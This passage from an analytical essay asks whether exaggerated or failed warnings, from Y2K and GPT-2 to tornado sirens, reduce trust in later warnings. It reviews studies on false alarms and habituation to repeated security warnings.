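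The failures also have to come from separate mistakes. If a source predicts that deepfakes will decide elections in three countries, and all three predictions rest on the same wrong idea about how voters make up their minds, the source has made one mistake. Counting it three times would lower belief in the next warning to 29%, when it should be closer to 50%.

A failed warning is also weaker evidence against a source who never sounded confident. Suppose a boy honestly says there is a 5% chance of a wolf, and a listener thinks the true figure is equally likely to have been 5% or 0.1%. When no wolf comes, the chance that 5% was correct drops from 50% to 49%. People who exaggerate make a 5% warning sound like a 70% warning, and a listener who takes them at their word should then lose as much trust in them as if they had meant 70%.

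When the same source warns about something else, how far her belief should fall depends on whether carefulness carries over between subjects. If a source's care about telephone scams is unrelated to its care about advanced AI, her belief in its warning about AI should stay at 60% after three failed warnings about scams. If she thinks there is an even chance that carefulness is a general habit, her belief should fall to about 44%, halfway between 60% and 29%. The link is weaker still when the second warning comes from a different source, as with the FTC and Dario Amodei. With a one in ten chance that the two share the same habits, three failed warnings from one would lower her belief in the other's warning from 60% to 57%.

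If a source makes an honest mistake about scams, that should lower belief in its warnings about catastrophic AI risk less than a deliberate exaggeration would, because a source that lied about one danger may well lie about another.

### When the precautions work

*The last word on Y2K* (Arthur, 2000) tells a story about a German town that heard rats would invade its public buildings in the year 1000. The town hired rat preventers at great expense, no rats appeared, and the embarrassed city fathers wanted to know why they had spent so much. The better a precaution works, the more the warning looks like a false alarm, which is sometimes called the prevention paradox.

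A sensible listener allows for the chance that precautions prevented the disaster. In the example above, suppose people heeded all three warnings and their precautions would have stopped nine out of ten disasters. Disaster is then almost as likely to be absent after a careful source's warning as after an exaggerator's, so three warnings without a disaster should lower belief in the next one only from 60% to 59%. But anyone whose prediction fails can say that the precautions worked. Checking that claim requires finding people who faced the same danger and did little about it.

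The Y2K computer bug is a good test because countries prepared for it so unevenly. Programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so a computer might mistake 2000 for 1900. In June 1998 Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the US Senate's committee on the problem, said he didn't know whether it would be "a bump in the road" or set off a major worldwide recession (reproduced in FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report*). Others predicted the end of the world as they knew it. Americans spent about $100 billion on preparations. Nothing very serious happened, though some credit card companies billed customers twice, some Medicare payments were late and a spy satellite worked less well than normal.

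In its final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), Bennett's Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem described a crisis averted and concluded that the effort was justified and the spending necessary. The committee had helped to lead the campaign it was assessing, and it admitted that the lack of trouble abroad was "somewhat surprising".

Quiggin (2005) argues in *The Y2K scare* that most of the money spent preparing for Y2K was wasted. His best evidence is Italy, which repaired only critical systems and whose official Y2K body first met in February 1999. Britain's Taskforce 2000 advised travellers to stay away from Italy and Germany around the new year, and the American and Australian governments planned to withdraw most embassy staff from some countries. Those countries were fine, as were the small businesses and schools in the English-speaking world that had made few preparations.

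The committee's explanations were that countries that started late copied the tools and experience of those that had started early, that multinational companies fixed their own systems abroad, and that many organisations turned their computers' clocks back. Supporters of the spending also said that less prepared countries relied less on computers. Quiggin accepts that this might be true of very poor countries, but calls it absurd for Italy. If the problem required engineers to check huge numbers of individual devices, Italy could not have fixed it at the last minute by copying other countries' work. If Italy could do that, Australia should have done the same.

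Quiggin had been a public sceptic before the date, so he too had a reputation at stake. The records of what went wrong are also incomplete. The committee found that 32 countries had reported no incidents to the official international website, although reliable news services had found many there. Firms had good reason to fix faults quietly, so many small failures may have gone unrecorded, but a collapse of the Italian banking or electricity system would have been hard to hide.

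The money was probably not all wasted, either. The market research company IDC estimated that hype had cost $70 billion worldwide, as Barton reported in the New Zealand Herald. IDC put total spending at $320 billion, so by its figures more than three quarters of the spending was not due to hype. Even Quiggin thinks a vigorous effort on the most critical systems made sense.

The warnings about old business software were about a real fault, the two-digit dates in payroll and accounting programs. The frightening predictions relied on *embedded chips*, the small processors inside lifts, power plants and other machinery. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2–3% of these chips to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, tests had put the figure at 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. Bennett's 1998 warning was a fair account of what he knew, but anyone still predicting disaster in December 1999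 was exaggerating.

Quiggin also explains why so few people objected. An official who recommended spending less would get little credit if he was right, and a great deal of blame, perhaps even a lawsuit, if anything broke. One who recommended spending more was safe either way, because he could always say the repairs had worked. Quiggin suggests that most organisations could have waited and repaired whatever failed. That was reasonable for a payroll system, but it would not work for an irreversible loss of control over AI.

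### The GPT-2 warning

AI's own famous example came on 14 February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly coherent text, and declined to release the full version because of concerns about misuse. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said that people might use such systems to write misleading news, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, and produce spam and phishing messages. These are mostly everyday dangers. But the listed authors include Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who later helped found Anthropic, so the same people have now warned about both everyday and catastrophic dangers.

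Many AI researchers thought OpenAI was showing off. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". A day after the announcement, the AI teaching group fast.ai published *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), which made a case for releasing the model but didn't claim to know whether OpenAI should have.

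OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages and published the largest version in November 2019. By then it had found that people rated the model's writing 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, and that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. It had also seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it admitted that it couldn't know about every threat. The prevention paradox, in which a successful precaution makes the warning look mistaken, is a weak defence of OpenAI's warning because the precaution lasted nine months, and Salesforce and others had released comparable models by then or soon after.

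Looking back at the episode in *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024) writes that every misuse on the list did happen, but mostly years later, with much better systems, and with less serious results than he and his colleagues had expected. They had missed the most disruptive use so far, which was people churning out low-grade text to make money. They had asked what an evil version of OpenAI would do with the technology, but few bad actors had anything like OpenAI's skills, so most misuse had to wait until the tools were easy to use.

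He also thinks OpenAI had too little evidence. It had compared fake news articles with real ones, but had run no experiment to support its warning about impersonation. He suspects that withholding the model made things worse by annoying other researchers into building their own versions to prove OpenAI wrong.

The GPT-2 warning was premature by the standard used for the three-second voice clone, but it was less exaggerated than people remember. Critics still attach the phrase "too dangerous to release" to it, though the phrase doesn't appear in the announcement. OpenAI called its decision an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". After this case, a listener should trust OpenAI's predictions about what will go wrong almost as much as before, but trust its predictions about timing and severity a good deal less.

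That distinction was useful in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to organisations that would use it to defend software. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* compares the two cases and finds that the second warning was backed by much better evidence. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years.

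About two months later, Anthropic opened the model to paying customers with added safeguards. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus saw this as a trick the same people had used since 2019, which he summed up as "scare, hype, release". In *Anthropic's new Mythos model*, Ingram describes a similar suspicion that the company is crying wolf while it has shares to sell.

The suspicion is fair, and a listener should start with less trust in a company that profits from seeming to have built something powerful. But the release proves little, because Anthropic had said in April that it planned to develop safeguards and then make models of this kind widely available. It would have done the same whether the danger was real or invented. The security flaws are better evidence because software engineers can check whether a bug exists without trusting the company that found it. The more of a warning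 outsiders can check, the less its source's past mistakes should matter.

### Warnings of catastrophe

Frontier-risk warnings are harder to judge by their record because events rarely prove them right or wrong. The 2023 statement that ranked AI with pandemics and nuclear war gave no date. That year, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton predicted AI smarter than people within 5 to 20 years, but nobody can show he was wrong until 2043. A source whose warnings can't be proved wrong neither loses nor gains credibility from them.

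Also, no one could live to see a warning of human extinction come true, so the record of such warnings would contain only failures however large the risk had been. Survival is some evidence that the risk is low, but it is too weak to distinguish a small risk from a tiny one. People would have about a 90% chance of getting through ten years if the chance of catastrophe were 1% a year, and about a 99% chance if it were 0.1%, so ten years without a catastrophe would be consistent with either figure.

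The cost–loss rule also gives poor guidance when the loss is everyone alive. *C/L* is then close to zero for almost any precaution, so the villagers should run up the hill at every warning, however weak the evidence. The rule is more useful for choosing between precautions. Clark, who still takes the risks seriously, worries about licences for AI developers, a worldwide halt and new government agencies. All of these sacrifice freedom or benefits, and governments rarely give back a power once they have it. He remains confident in OpenAI's much less burdensome 2019 proposal that governments track what AI systems can do and how they affect society. A listener who has halved her trust in AI companies should still want this tracking, while asking for better evidence before she supports a halt.

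People who fear an AI catastrophe disagree about how early to sound the alarm. Some argue that if a disaster would do 100 times more harm than preventing it would, up to 99 false alarms are justified. Their main worry is that if one failed warning is enough to make a person look foolish, everyone will keep quiet until the danger is obvious, which may be too late. They would rather track how accurate people's predictions are than mock anyone whose warning doesn't come true.

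When AI risk suddenly became front-page news in 2023, others worried that the publicity had come too soon. If dangerous AI was still decades away, people would laugh at the panic in 2028, perhaps just as the real danger was approaching. They wanted campaigners to say openly that dangerous AI might be more than ten years away. A common reply was that AI would keep improving in the meantime, making the warnings seem more sensible. The progress from GPT-2, which wrote passable prose, to Mythos, which finds security flaws, supports that reply so far.

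Advocates of early warning are right about what listeners ought to do, but a warner can't ignore how listeners really behave, as Roulston and Smith's villagers illustrate. The disagreement depends on whether better evidence will arrive in time to act on it. If it will, a warner can wait and protect her credibility, but waiting is pointless if the first undeniable sign of danger comes too late for anyone to act on her warning.

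Critics say that AI safety advocates have already cried wolf. They rarely quote a specific, dated prediction of catastrophe that failed. They often point to calls for regulation instead, but people can want a fire inspection without predicting a fire. The critics have a stronger case when campaigners have proposed strict rules for systems no more powerful than ones already in public use. Those proposals implied that the systems might be very dangerous, and people could see that they weren't.

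*Should we cry "wolf"?*, a short forum post, imagines shepherds who spot a wolf the size of a chihuahua. If they shout, the villagers will expect a monster and feel cheated. If they don't, the villagers may learn to ignore a wolf the size of a corgi, then larger ones, and eventually a full-grown one. One commenter replied that the villagers are raising these wolf cubs themselves. Another suggested telling the villagers to prepare for a real wolf, since they clearly hadn't trained the small one well enough. The second reply is the best answer because it is true. Nobody has told the villagers that the small wolf will eat the flock, and they can look at it for themselves.

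## Do false alarms make people ignore later warnings?

Researchers have studied how real people respond to false alarms mostly by looking at tornado warnings in the United States. About 1,200 tornadoes strike the country each year, and the National Weather Service records both the tornadoes and its warnings. This makes false alarms easy to count, but their effect is much harder to measure. Some researchers find that tornadoes kill more people in places with many false alarms, while others find that false alarms don't change what people do.

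### Cancelled shocks

Shlomo Breznitz, the psychologist who wrote *Cry Wolf*, did the early laboratory work, threatening people with a painful electric shock and then calling it off. Every false alarm lowered people's trust in the warning system, according to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*. Because Breznitz decided which threats would be empty, he could be fairly confident that the false alarms caused the loss of trust.

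But his subjects had little other information. A family that hears a tornado siren can look at the sky, turn on the television or ring a neighbour. After Hawaii's false missile alert in 2018, people talked in driveways and online before deciding what to do. People may also act on a warning they no longer trust. Someone who thinks the siren is usually wrong may still go down to the basement, because it takes only ten minutes.

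### Deaths and injuries

The best evidence that false alarms lead to more deaths is *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009), which compared tornadoes across the United States from 1986 to 2004. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false, even after adjusting for differences such as the tornado's strength and how far ahead the warning came. Where that share was one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical gap between an area and the average), expected deaths were 12–29% higher and injuries 14–32% higher. The effect remained when Simmons and Sutter changed the size of the areas and the number of years they counted.

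A small change in behaviour could produce numbers that large. Suppose 80% of people normally take shelter, and everyone who dies is among the 20% who don't. If false alarms persuade another 4% of people to stay where they are, the group in danger grows from 20% to 24%, and deaths rise by a fifth. A survey could easily miss a change of four percentage points.

Simmons and Sutter did not know whether the victims had heard a warning and ignored it. Areas with many false alarms may also be dangerous for other reasons. For example, forecasters probably make more mistakes where storms are hard to see, and residents would have trouble seeing them too. The study is good evidence that false alarms and deaths are correlated, but weaker evidence that false alarms cause deaths.

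### What people remember doing

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, telephoned 804 households, each within about a month of one of 17 storms between 2008 and 2010, and asked what people had done. They compared the answers with the false alarm ratio in each household's county over three years.

People in counties with higher ratios were less likely to have taken any protective action. The team estimated that a rise of ten percentage points in the ratio went with about 18% lower odds of acting. If 60% of people would have acted at the lower ratio, about 55% would have acted at the higher one. The same rise went with about 39% lower odds of taking shelter.

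These people didn't seem to know how common false alarms were in their area. When asked to rate the frequency from 1 to 10, 65% answered 1 or 2, although more than half of the warnings were false in most of the areas. After the team controlled for other factors, the actual share of false warnings in a county didn't predict people's answers, and their answers didn't predict what they did.

People may learn to take sirens less seriously without keeping count of false alarms, but large differences between the storms could also explain the result. All 804 people lived in just 17 counties, so Trainor and colleagues had at most 17 different ratios to compare. Riley County in Kansas had a violent tornado, while the warnings in Denver and Tulsa were false alarms. People have more reason to shelter from a tornado they can see than from one that never forms, and the team's list of factors didn't include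 the strength of the storm. Each county's ratio also covered the year of the storm itself, so a false alarm could raise the ratio used to explain why people didn't shelter during it.

The team urged "significant caution" about the result. They called only landlines, just 11% of the numbers led to an interview, and two thirds of respondents were women.

In a much larger 2019 study, Lim, Liu and Egnoto ran four online surveys in the southeastern United States in 2016 and compared about 4,000 people's answers with five years of warnings in their counties. On average, 87–88% of the warnings in a respondent's county had been false, but respondents estimated about 39%. Their estimates had practically no correlation with the actual percentages.

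People in counties with more false alarms were no less likely to say they had taken action. Lim and colleagues' published margins of error imply, at the 95% confidence level, that a ten-point rise in the false alarm ratio lowered the odds of acting by at most 3% in one pair of surveys and 6% in the other. Both limits are well below the 18% reduction that Trainor and colleagues estimated.

### Why the studies disagree

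The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Simmons and Sutter counted casualties, which don't rely on anyone's memory but depend on many things besides how people respond to a warning. Trainor's team phoned people soon after the storm. Lim's respondents may have had to recall events from much longer ago, and people may remember themselves as more careful than they were.

The ratio is also very hard for an ordinary person to notice. The average respondent in Lim's surveys lived in a county that had received 12 or 13 tornado warnings in five years. At that rate, a county where 80% of warnings are false and one where 90% are false differ by about one tornado in five years. That difference is unlikely to change anyone's behaviour.

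Lim and colleagues also found that people who thought false alarms were common were *more* likely to take action. An earlier study of students in Nebraska had found the opposite. The wording of the surveys may explain the odd result. Respondents rated how frequent false alarms were, on a scale from "never" to "certainly", rather than what share of warnings were false. Someone who pays close attention to warnings will notice more false ones, and will probably also take shelter more often. Consistent with this, people who thought false alarms were frequent were no less likely to call the alerts accurate. If they had been thinking of the share of warnings that were false, they should have been less likely to do so.

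Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, surveyed a large sample of people in one region of the United States. People who thought their warning system was accurate trusted the National Weather Service more, and those who trusted it more said they would be more likely to protect themselves in response to a hypothetical warning. The researchers also compared people's impressions of accuracy with the records and found that actual errors partly explained those impressions. This suggests that people do notice false alarms, contrary to what Trainor and Lim found.

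However, people may not respond to a real tornado the way they say they would respond to an imaginary one. The influence could also run the other way, because people who already like their local forecaster may forgive or forget mistakes. Trainor's survey supports this to some extent, since people who trusted their weather providers reported fewer false alarms, regardless of their county's actual false alarm rate.

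The weather service counts a tornado warning as a false alarm if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in effect. Trainor and colleagues asked people to define "false alarm" themselves.

| What people said a false alarm was | Share |
|---|---|
| A reasonable warning of something that didn't happen as predicted | 41% |
| A warning given without good cause | 35% |
| Didn't know | 9% |
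| A test or a faulty siren | 7% |
| Nothing happened, with no further explanation | 6% |
| There is no such thing | 2% |

Some people in the second group talked about honest mistakes, such as a spotter who thought he saw a funnel cloud, but others said that forecasters had lied to them. By contrast, a woman whose neighbours lost their roofs to a tornado just outside the warned area may feel that the warning was right and she was lucky, even though the official count treats her experience as a false alarm. Nobody corrects her, because the weather service has no system for telling the public that a warning was false.

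In Trainor's survey, how people defined a false alarm did not predict whether they acted on warnings, although one would expect people who blame the forecasters to be the first to stop listening.

Many people seem to tolerate false alarms. When Lim and colleagues asked how a false alarm would affect them, 58% agreed that they would be *more* likely to listen to the next warning and follow directions. But 44% said they would be more critical of it and 38% said they would second-guess it, so some people must have expected to be both more likely to listen and more critical. After a false alarm, people mainly reported relief and gratitude, and they were no angrier than during the warning itself. When people explained why they had not acted in a past tornado, 1,341 said they hadn't thought the storm was a threat, and only 459 said they hadn't believed the alert was accurate.

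### Fewer false alarms, more missed tornadoes

The weather service tried to reduce false alarms without waiting for researchers to agree on their effects. In May 2011 a tornado killed 158 people in Joplin, Missouri, despite timely and accurate warnings. The service concluded in its own assessment that frequent sirens had left many residents complacent. That may have been habituation rather than a cry-wolf effect, but the finding helped persuade forecasters to give fewer false alarms. James Spann, a television weatherman in Birmingham, Alabama, where almost 80% of warnings were false, said he had no doubt that the high false alarm ratio had killed people that year.

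Forecasters then began waiting for more evidence before issuing warnings, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. Harold Brooks, a scientist at the National Severe Storms Laboratory, called this "a higher threshold for warning".

| | 2011 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm ratio | 73% | 70% |
| Tornadoes detected | 75% | 58% |
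| Average notice | 15 minutes | 8 minutes |

The trade-off was less bad than the false alarm ratio suggests, though the ratio fell only three points while 17 more tornadoes in every hundred went undetected. If each warning covers at most one tornado, the 2011 figures imply about 200 false alarms for every 100 tornadoes, and the 2015 figures about 135. People therefore heard roughly a third fewer false alarms per tornado, even though the share of warnings that were false hardly changed.

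Average notice also fell partly because the official figure counts a tornado without a warning as zero minutes, so missing more tornadoes lowers it. Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, found that for tornadoes with advance warning, average notice fell from about 19 minutes before 2012 to just under 16 minutes in the five years after. Most of the additional missed tornadoes were weak ones, which seldom kill anyone.

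Even so, the research gave the service little reason to expect the change to save lives. Simmons and Sutter had found that false alarms and shorter notice did about equal harm, and concluded that forecasters could not reduce casualties by trading one for the other. Lim and colleagues went further and advised forecasters to issue a tornado warning when in doubt.

### Hurricanes that turned away

False alarms about hurricanes disrupt people's lives much more than false alarms about tornadoes, because an evacuation may mean a long drive, a hotel stay and lost wages rather than a short time in the basement. If false alarms make people ignore later warnings, they ought to do so with hurricanes.

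In 1996, hurricanes Bertha and Fran both seemed to be heading for South Carolina, and people evacuated the coast each time, but both storms came ashore in North Carolina. *Crying Wolf* (Dow 1998) presents research by Dow and Susan Cutter on how South Carolinians responded to the two evacuations. Later researchers cite the study as evidence against a cry-wolf effect. People seemed to base their decisions on their own situation and the risks they were willing to run, and they felt that official warnings didn't take these into account. Earl Baker also concluded, in a 1991 analysis of hurricane evacuations, that most people who evacuate unnecessarily will evacuate again the next time they are warned.

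People forgive a hurricane that misses them more easily than most false alarms because they can see that the danger was real. They can follow the storm on television for days and see the damage when it hits the next state. The result may not apply to warnings of something that never appears. It also covers only two evacuations, and in other surveys people who stayed often gave earlier false alarms as a reason, though someone who never wanted to leave might give that reason anyway.

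### Salting the roads

Experiments can settle questions that surveys can't, because researchers control how many false alarms each person gets. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports one such experiment, which used a computer game about icy roads. LeClerc's doctoral thesis, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), gives the details.

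The players were 388 students at the University of Washington. LeClerc excluded 34 who didn't seem to take the task seriously or who salted every night, leaving 354. Each played the manager of a road maintenance company for 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 of imaginary money, and leaving them unsalted on a freezing night brought a $5,000 penalty. The cost–loss ratio was therefore 20%, so it paid to salt whenever the chance of freezing was at least that high. Students who did well won a few real dollars.

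Each night the students saw a temperature forecast, and most also saw a computer's advice on whether to salt. A control group saw only the forecast. LeClerc varied how often the advice was a false alarm by changing the chance of freezing at which the computer recommended salt. This threshold was 10% for some students and 20%, 30% or 40% for others. Half of the students who got advice also saw the chance of freezing.

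LeClerc measured compliance by comparing the advised students with the control group. A score of 1.00 means the advice made no difference, and 1.10 means students made the recommended choice about 10% more often than they would have without it.

| Computer advises salt at | Nights it advised salt (of 60) | False alarm ratio | Freezing nights missed (of 18) | Compliance with advice alone | Compliance with advice and probability |
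|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 68% | 0 | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| 20% | 45 | 64% | 2 | 1.11 | 1.20 |
| 30% | 30 | 60% | 6 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| 40% | 15 | 53% | 11 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Students with the most false alarms followed the advice less than students in the two middle groups, and they made worse decisions. This is a modest cry-wolf effect. Students with the fewest false alarms also followed the advice less, even though they said they trusted the forecasts more than the group with the most false alarms did. They had seen the computer give no warning before 11 of the 18 freezing nights, so they had good reason not to rely on it.

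The comparison between the middle groups is the most useful for officials because it corresponds to Roulston and Smith's proposal to raise the warning threshold. Among students who saw only the advice, raising the threshold from 20% to 30% made no significant difference to compliance, trust or the quality of their decisions.

Telling students the probability worked better. With the threshold at 20%, giving the probability raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20 and cut the average expected cost from $1,050 to $991 a night. The control group's cost was $1,084, and students who followed the computer's advice exactly would have averaged $920. Trust also rose, from 2.4 to 2.8 on a six-point scale, but that difference could have been due to chance.

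Later papers have summarised this experiment in conflicting ways. Lim and colleagues cite it once as research that "strongly suggests no false alarm effect" and elsewhere as evidence of a moderate effect. The results give some support to both readings, since very frequent false alarms did harm but slightly reducing their number did not help.

The experiment may even overstate the harm. A computer that recommends salt on 56 nights out of 60 gives almost no information, so a student may ignore it for that reason rather than because its past mistakes reduced their trust. The false alarm ratios also ranged only from 53% to 68%, so the experiment can't show what would happen if almost every warning came true.

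In an earlier version of the game, LeClerc tried explaining to students why good advice would often look wrong. Some read about the mathematics, and others read that the benefits would appear only over the long run, as with repeated coin tosses. Neither explanation raised their trust or improved their overall results. This suggests that teaching people about probability in advance may not prevent a cry-wolf effect. Explaining afterwards why a particular alarm was false may work better, but LeClerc didn't test that.

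Giving probabilities can also lead people to take too few precautions. In another early version, salting was worthwhile when the chance of freezing was above 17%, but between 17% and 23%, students who saw the probability salted less often than others. They apparently thought such a small chance wasn't worth $1,000. Adding the computer's advice to the probability removed most of this disadvantage. Forecasters who warn of a small chance of a great disaster should therefore also say what people ought to do about it.

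### Alarms at work

The cry-wolf effect is clearest among people who deal with alarms all day. In laboratory studies that LeClerc reviews, people responded more slowly to alarms that were often false, and drivers were more likely to heed a warning system that gave fewer false alarms. In intensive care units, repeated false alarms can wear nurses down and put patients at risk.

In experiments by the psychologist James Bliss, which Lim and colleagues cite, people responded to alarms roughly in proportion to how likely they thought a real emergency was. If an alarm is right a quarter of the time, someone who behaves this way responds to about a quarter of the alarms and misses about three quarters of the real emergencies. Responding this way is a bad policy when checking takes a minute and a missed emergency kills someone. Still, false alarms reduce responses much less sharply here than Roulston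 and Smith assumed in their example.

Experts with other sources of information can cope with many false alarms. Wickens and colleagues (2009) analysed 495 alerts that warned American air traffic controllers of possible collisions, nearly half of which were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that they ignored true alerts or took longer to respond. Controllers can see the aircraft on their screens, and they had often changed a plane's course before the alert sounded. They seem to have used the alerts as a backup to their own judgement.

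Recent work on driving also suggests that a flawed warning can be better than none. Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, showed 46 young drivers real dashcam videos and asked them to spot the hazard. Beeps helped them find it faster even when the timing was off. When the beep came half a second early, they responded about a fifth of a second sooner than when it came exactly on time, and they were only slightly less accurate than with no beep. Every video contained a hazard, so the experiment didn't test false alarms. But Song and Wolfe also cite simulator studies in which drivers braked sooner with a warning system than without one, even though more than 20% of its warnings were false.

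Missed events can also damage trust in forecasts. In a 2023 online experiment led by Katharina Hembach-Stunden, people received forecasts for ten seasons and could spend points on protection against extreme weather. Those whose forecasts gave many false alarms spent less than those with accurate forecasts, a cry-wolf effect. Those whose forecasts often missed extreme seasons spent more, whether or not there was a warning, because they had stopped trusting forecasts of safe seasons.

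### How large the effect is, and when it appears

These studies measured different things, so averaging their results would make little sense. For tornado warnings, a ten-point rise in the false alarm ratio probably lowers the share of people who act by between zero and five percentage points. The upper end comes from Trainor and colleagues' survey, and the lower end from Lim and colleagues'. The true figure is probably nearer the lower end, because Lim and colleagues' survey covered many more counties, and Trainor and colleagues' result could easily reflect differences between storms rather than an effect of false alarms. Simmons and Sutter's casualty figures are the main reason not to settle on zero, since even a fall of one or two points could lead to more deaths.

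Other influences are much stronger than false alarms. In Trainor's survey, households without an emergency plan had less than half the odds of acting of households with one. By the same estimates, the false alarm ratio would have to rise by almost 40 points to lower the odds as much. An official with a limited budget would probably save more people by helping families make a plan than by trying to eliminate a few false alarms.

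The effect is likely to be larger when one system gives many false alarms, people quickly learn that each was false, and they have no other way to judge the danger. Carnation, Washington, meets all these conditions. It lies below a dam, and its siren went off by mistake eight times between 2020 and 2024. The first time, a loudspeaker announced that the dam had failed, and terrified residents sat in traffic expecting a flood. Collienne Becker, one of those residents, told Nautilus that if the siren sounded again she would wait to find out whether it was real. Each time it went off, the mayor drove up to the evacuation site and found that nobody else was coming. The alarms were caused by faulty equipment and human error, not an uncertain forecast, so they could not be excused as near misses. Even so, the director of the local senior centre said the experience had left her staff better prepared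 to evacuate.

Everyday AI warnings mostly don't meet these conditions. If a man reads 20 alerts about cloned voices and never gets such a call, nobody tells him afterwards that the danger never existed, so he hasn't experienced 20 false alarms the way Carnation's residents experienced eight. He is more likely to notice whether a prediction came true if it had a deadline and wide publicity, like the prediction that deepfakes would upend the 2024 elections.

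## Does frequent warning dull attention even when the warnings are true?

Someone who reads 20 alerts about cloned voices may stop noticing them without deciding that they are wrong. This would be habituation, which can happen without exaggeration or false alarms. Most of the evidence on habituation to warnings comes from computer security, because computer users see the same warnings repeatedly and researchers can record what they click.

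### What happens when a warning repeats

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) explains the process with a theory from 1970. When a person first sees a warning, their brain forms a model of it and unconsciously compares later warnings with that model. If a later warning matches, the person pays less attention to it and relies on their memory of the first one. Their attention returns when a warning doesn't match.

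When the warnings stop, a listener's mental model of them fades, so a rest restores some of her response, but *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation* notes that some kinds of repetition have effects lasting days or weeks. People habituate faster to frequent signals and more slowly to strong ones, according to *Nonassociative learning as gated neural integrator and differentiator in stimulus-response pathways*. Habituation can also carry over to similar signals, which psychologists call *generalisation*. A novel signal can revive the response, but this effect also weakens with repetition.

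Vance and his team measured how attention to repeated warnings declined in 15 people, who spent half an hour in a brain scanner on each of five days. Each day they saw 20 computer-security warnings four times each, always with the same design, and another 20 whose design varied with a warning symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom. The average number of times people's eyes settled on an image fell by about a fifth over the week, from 9.1 to 7.35. Attention recovered a little overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline. People got used to the varied warnings more slowly.

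The team mixed in new images every day so they could separate habituation from tiredness. But looking at 260 images a day in a scanner is very different from ordinary life, and the participants had no real decisions to make.

### Ignoring warnings they still believed

The same team's second experiment was more realistic. For three weeks, 102 students used an app store that the researchers had built but presented as someone else's. Every weekday, the students had to install three apps on their own phones and rank them. Before each installation, a message listed what the app would be allowed to do. The researchers told the students never to install an app that could charge purchases to their credit card, delete their photos, record them through the microphone at any time or sell their browsing data. The students passed a quiz on these four rules and knew they could lose course credit if they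 broke them too often.

At first, students in both groups rejected 87% of the forbidden apps. After three weeks, those whose warnings always looked the same rejected 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing rejected 76%.

The students saw fewer than five permission messages a day on average, but the small effect of each one added up. The team estimated that, in the group with the fixed design, each additional message lowered the odds of rejecting a forbidden app by about 2.7%. A student saw about 71 messages over the three weeks. Starting from odds of 8 to 1, 71 reductions of that size leave odds of about 1.2 to 1, or a 54% chance of rejecting the app. A break of a day or more roughly doubled the odds of rejecting the next forbidden app, though that estimate is imprecise.

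The warnings were staged, and the researchers had made sure that the apps were safe. A student who installed a forbidden app and found his photos still there the next morning may have concluded that the warnings were false. That would be a cry-wolf effect rather than habituation. But students in both groups could draw that conclusion, and it doesn't readily explain why changing a warning's colour or animation made so much difference.

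The students also seem to have kept believing in the danger. At the end, they rated their concern about the four forbidden permissions at an average of 6.03 out of 7, compared with 1.97 for harmless permissions such as setting an alarm. Some of the decline was probably due to impatience, since rejecting an app meant finding another. Still, the students knew which warnings mattered, and by the end they installed almost half of the forbidden apps when the design never changed.

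### Harmless messages and serious warnings

For everyday AI warnings to dull people's response to frontier-risk warnings, habituation has to carry over from one kind of message to another. Vance, Eargle and colleagues tested in *The Fog of Warnings* (2019) whether habituation to harmless notifications carries over to security warnings that people had not seen before in the experiment.

Six hundred Americans recruited online sorted pictures of Batman into cartoons and photographs. They believed each picture came from a live external website that might put their computers at risk. They had ten seconds per picture and thought mistakes would reduce their bonus. After each picture, a box showed them how they were doing, and they had to click "continue" to dismiss it.

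Each person also saw one message of a different kind. Half saw it after the first picture, before any notifications, and half saw it after the fifteenth, having dismissed 14 notifications. For most people the message was one of four imitations of real Firefox browser messages, two of which looked like the notifications. The percentages below are calculated from the researchers' published odds.

| Message | Looked like the notifications? | Clicked through, no notifications first | Clicked through, after 14 notifications |
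|---|---|---|---|
| Website wants to know your location | Very | 25% | 46% |
| Website wants to install a browser extension | Fairly | 25% | 39% |
| Save a program file | No | 3% | 3% |
| Open a spreadsheet that can run code | No | 13% | 8% |

Dismissing 14 harmless notifications nearly doubled the share of people who let a website access their location. The odds rose by a factor of 2.60 for the location request and 1.95 for the extension, although the extension result only just passed a lenient statistical test.

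The remaining participants saw a picture of a yellow duck instead of a security message. If people were simply tired or rushing by the fifteenth picture, they should have dismissed the duck faster too, but their speed did not change significantly. Responses to the location request were about 1.1 seconds faster, and responses to the extension request were about 0.7 seconds faster. As in the app-store experiment, people's stated concern about the messages followed the same pattern whether or not they had seen the notifications.

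The evidence that resemblance matters is weaker than the evidence that habituation carries over. Only about 3% of people clicked through the message about saving a program, so the experiment could easily have missed a large change in the odds. People also responded to that message about half a second sooner after the notifications. Vance and colleagues treat this as no change, although the difference is statistically significant by their published figures. The four messages asked for different things, and people may be more careful about program files than about their location. The researchers acknowledge that participants could also have been learning where to click.

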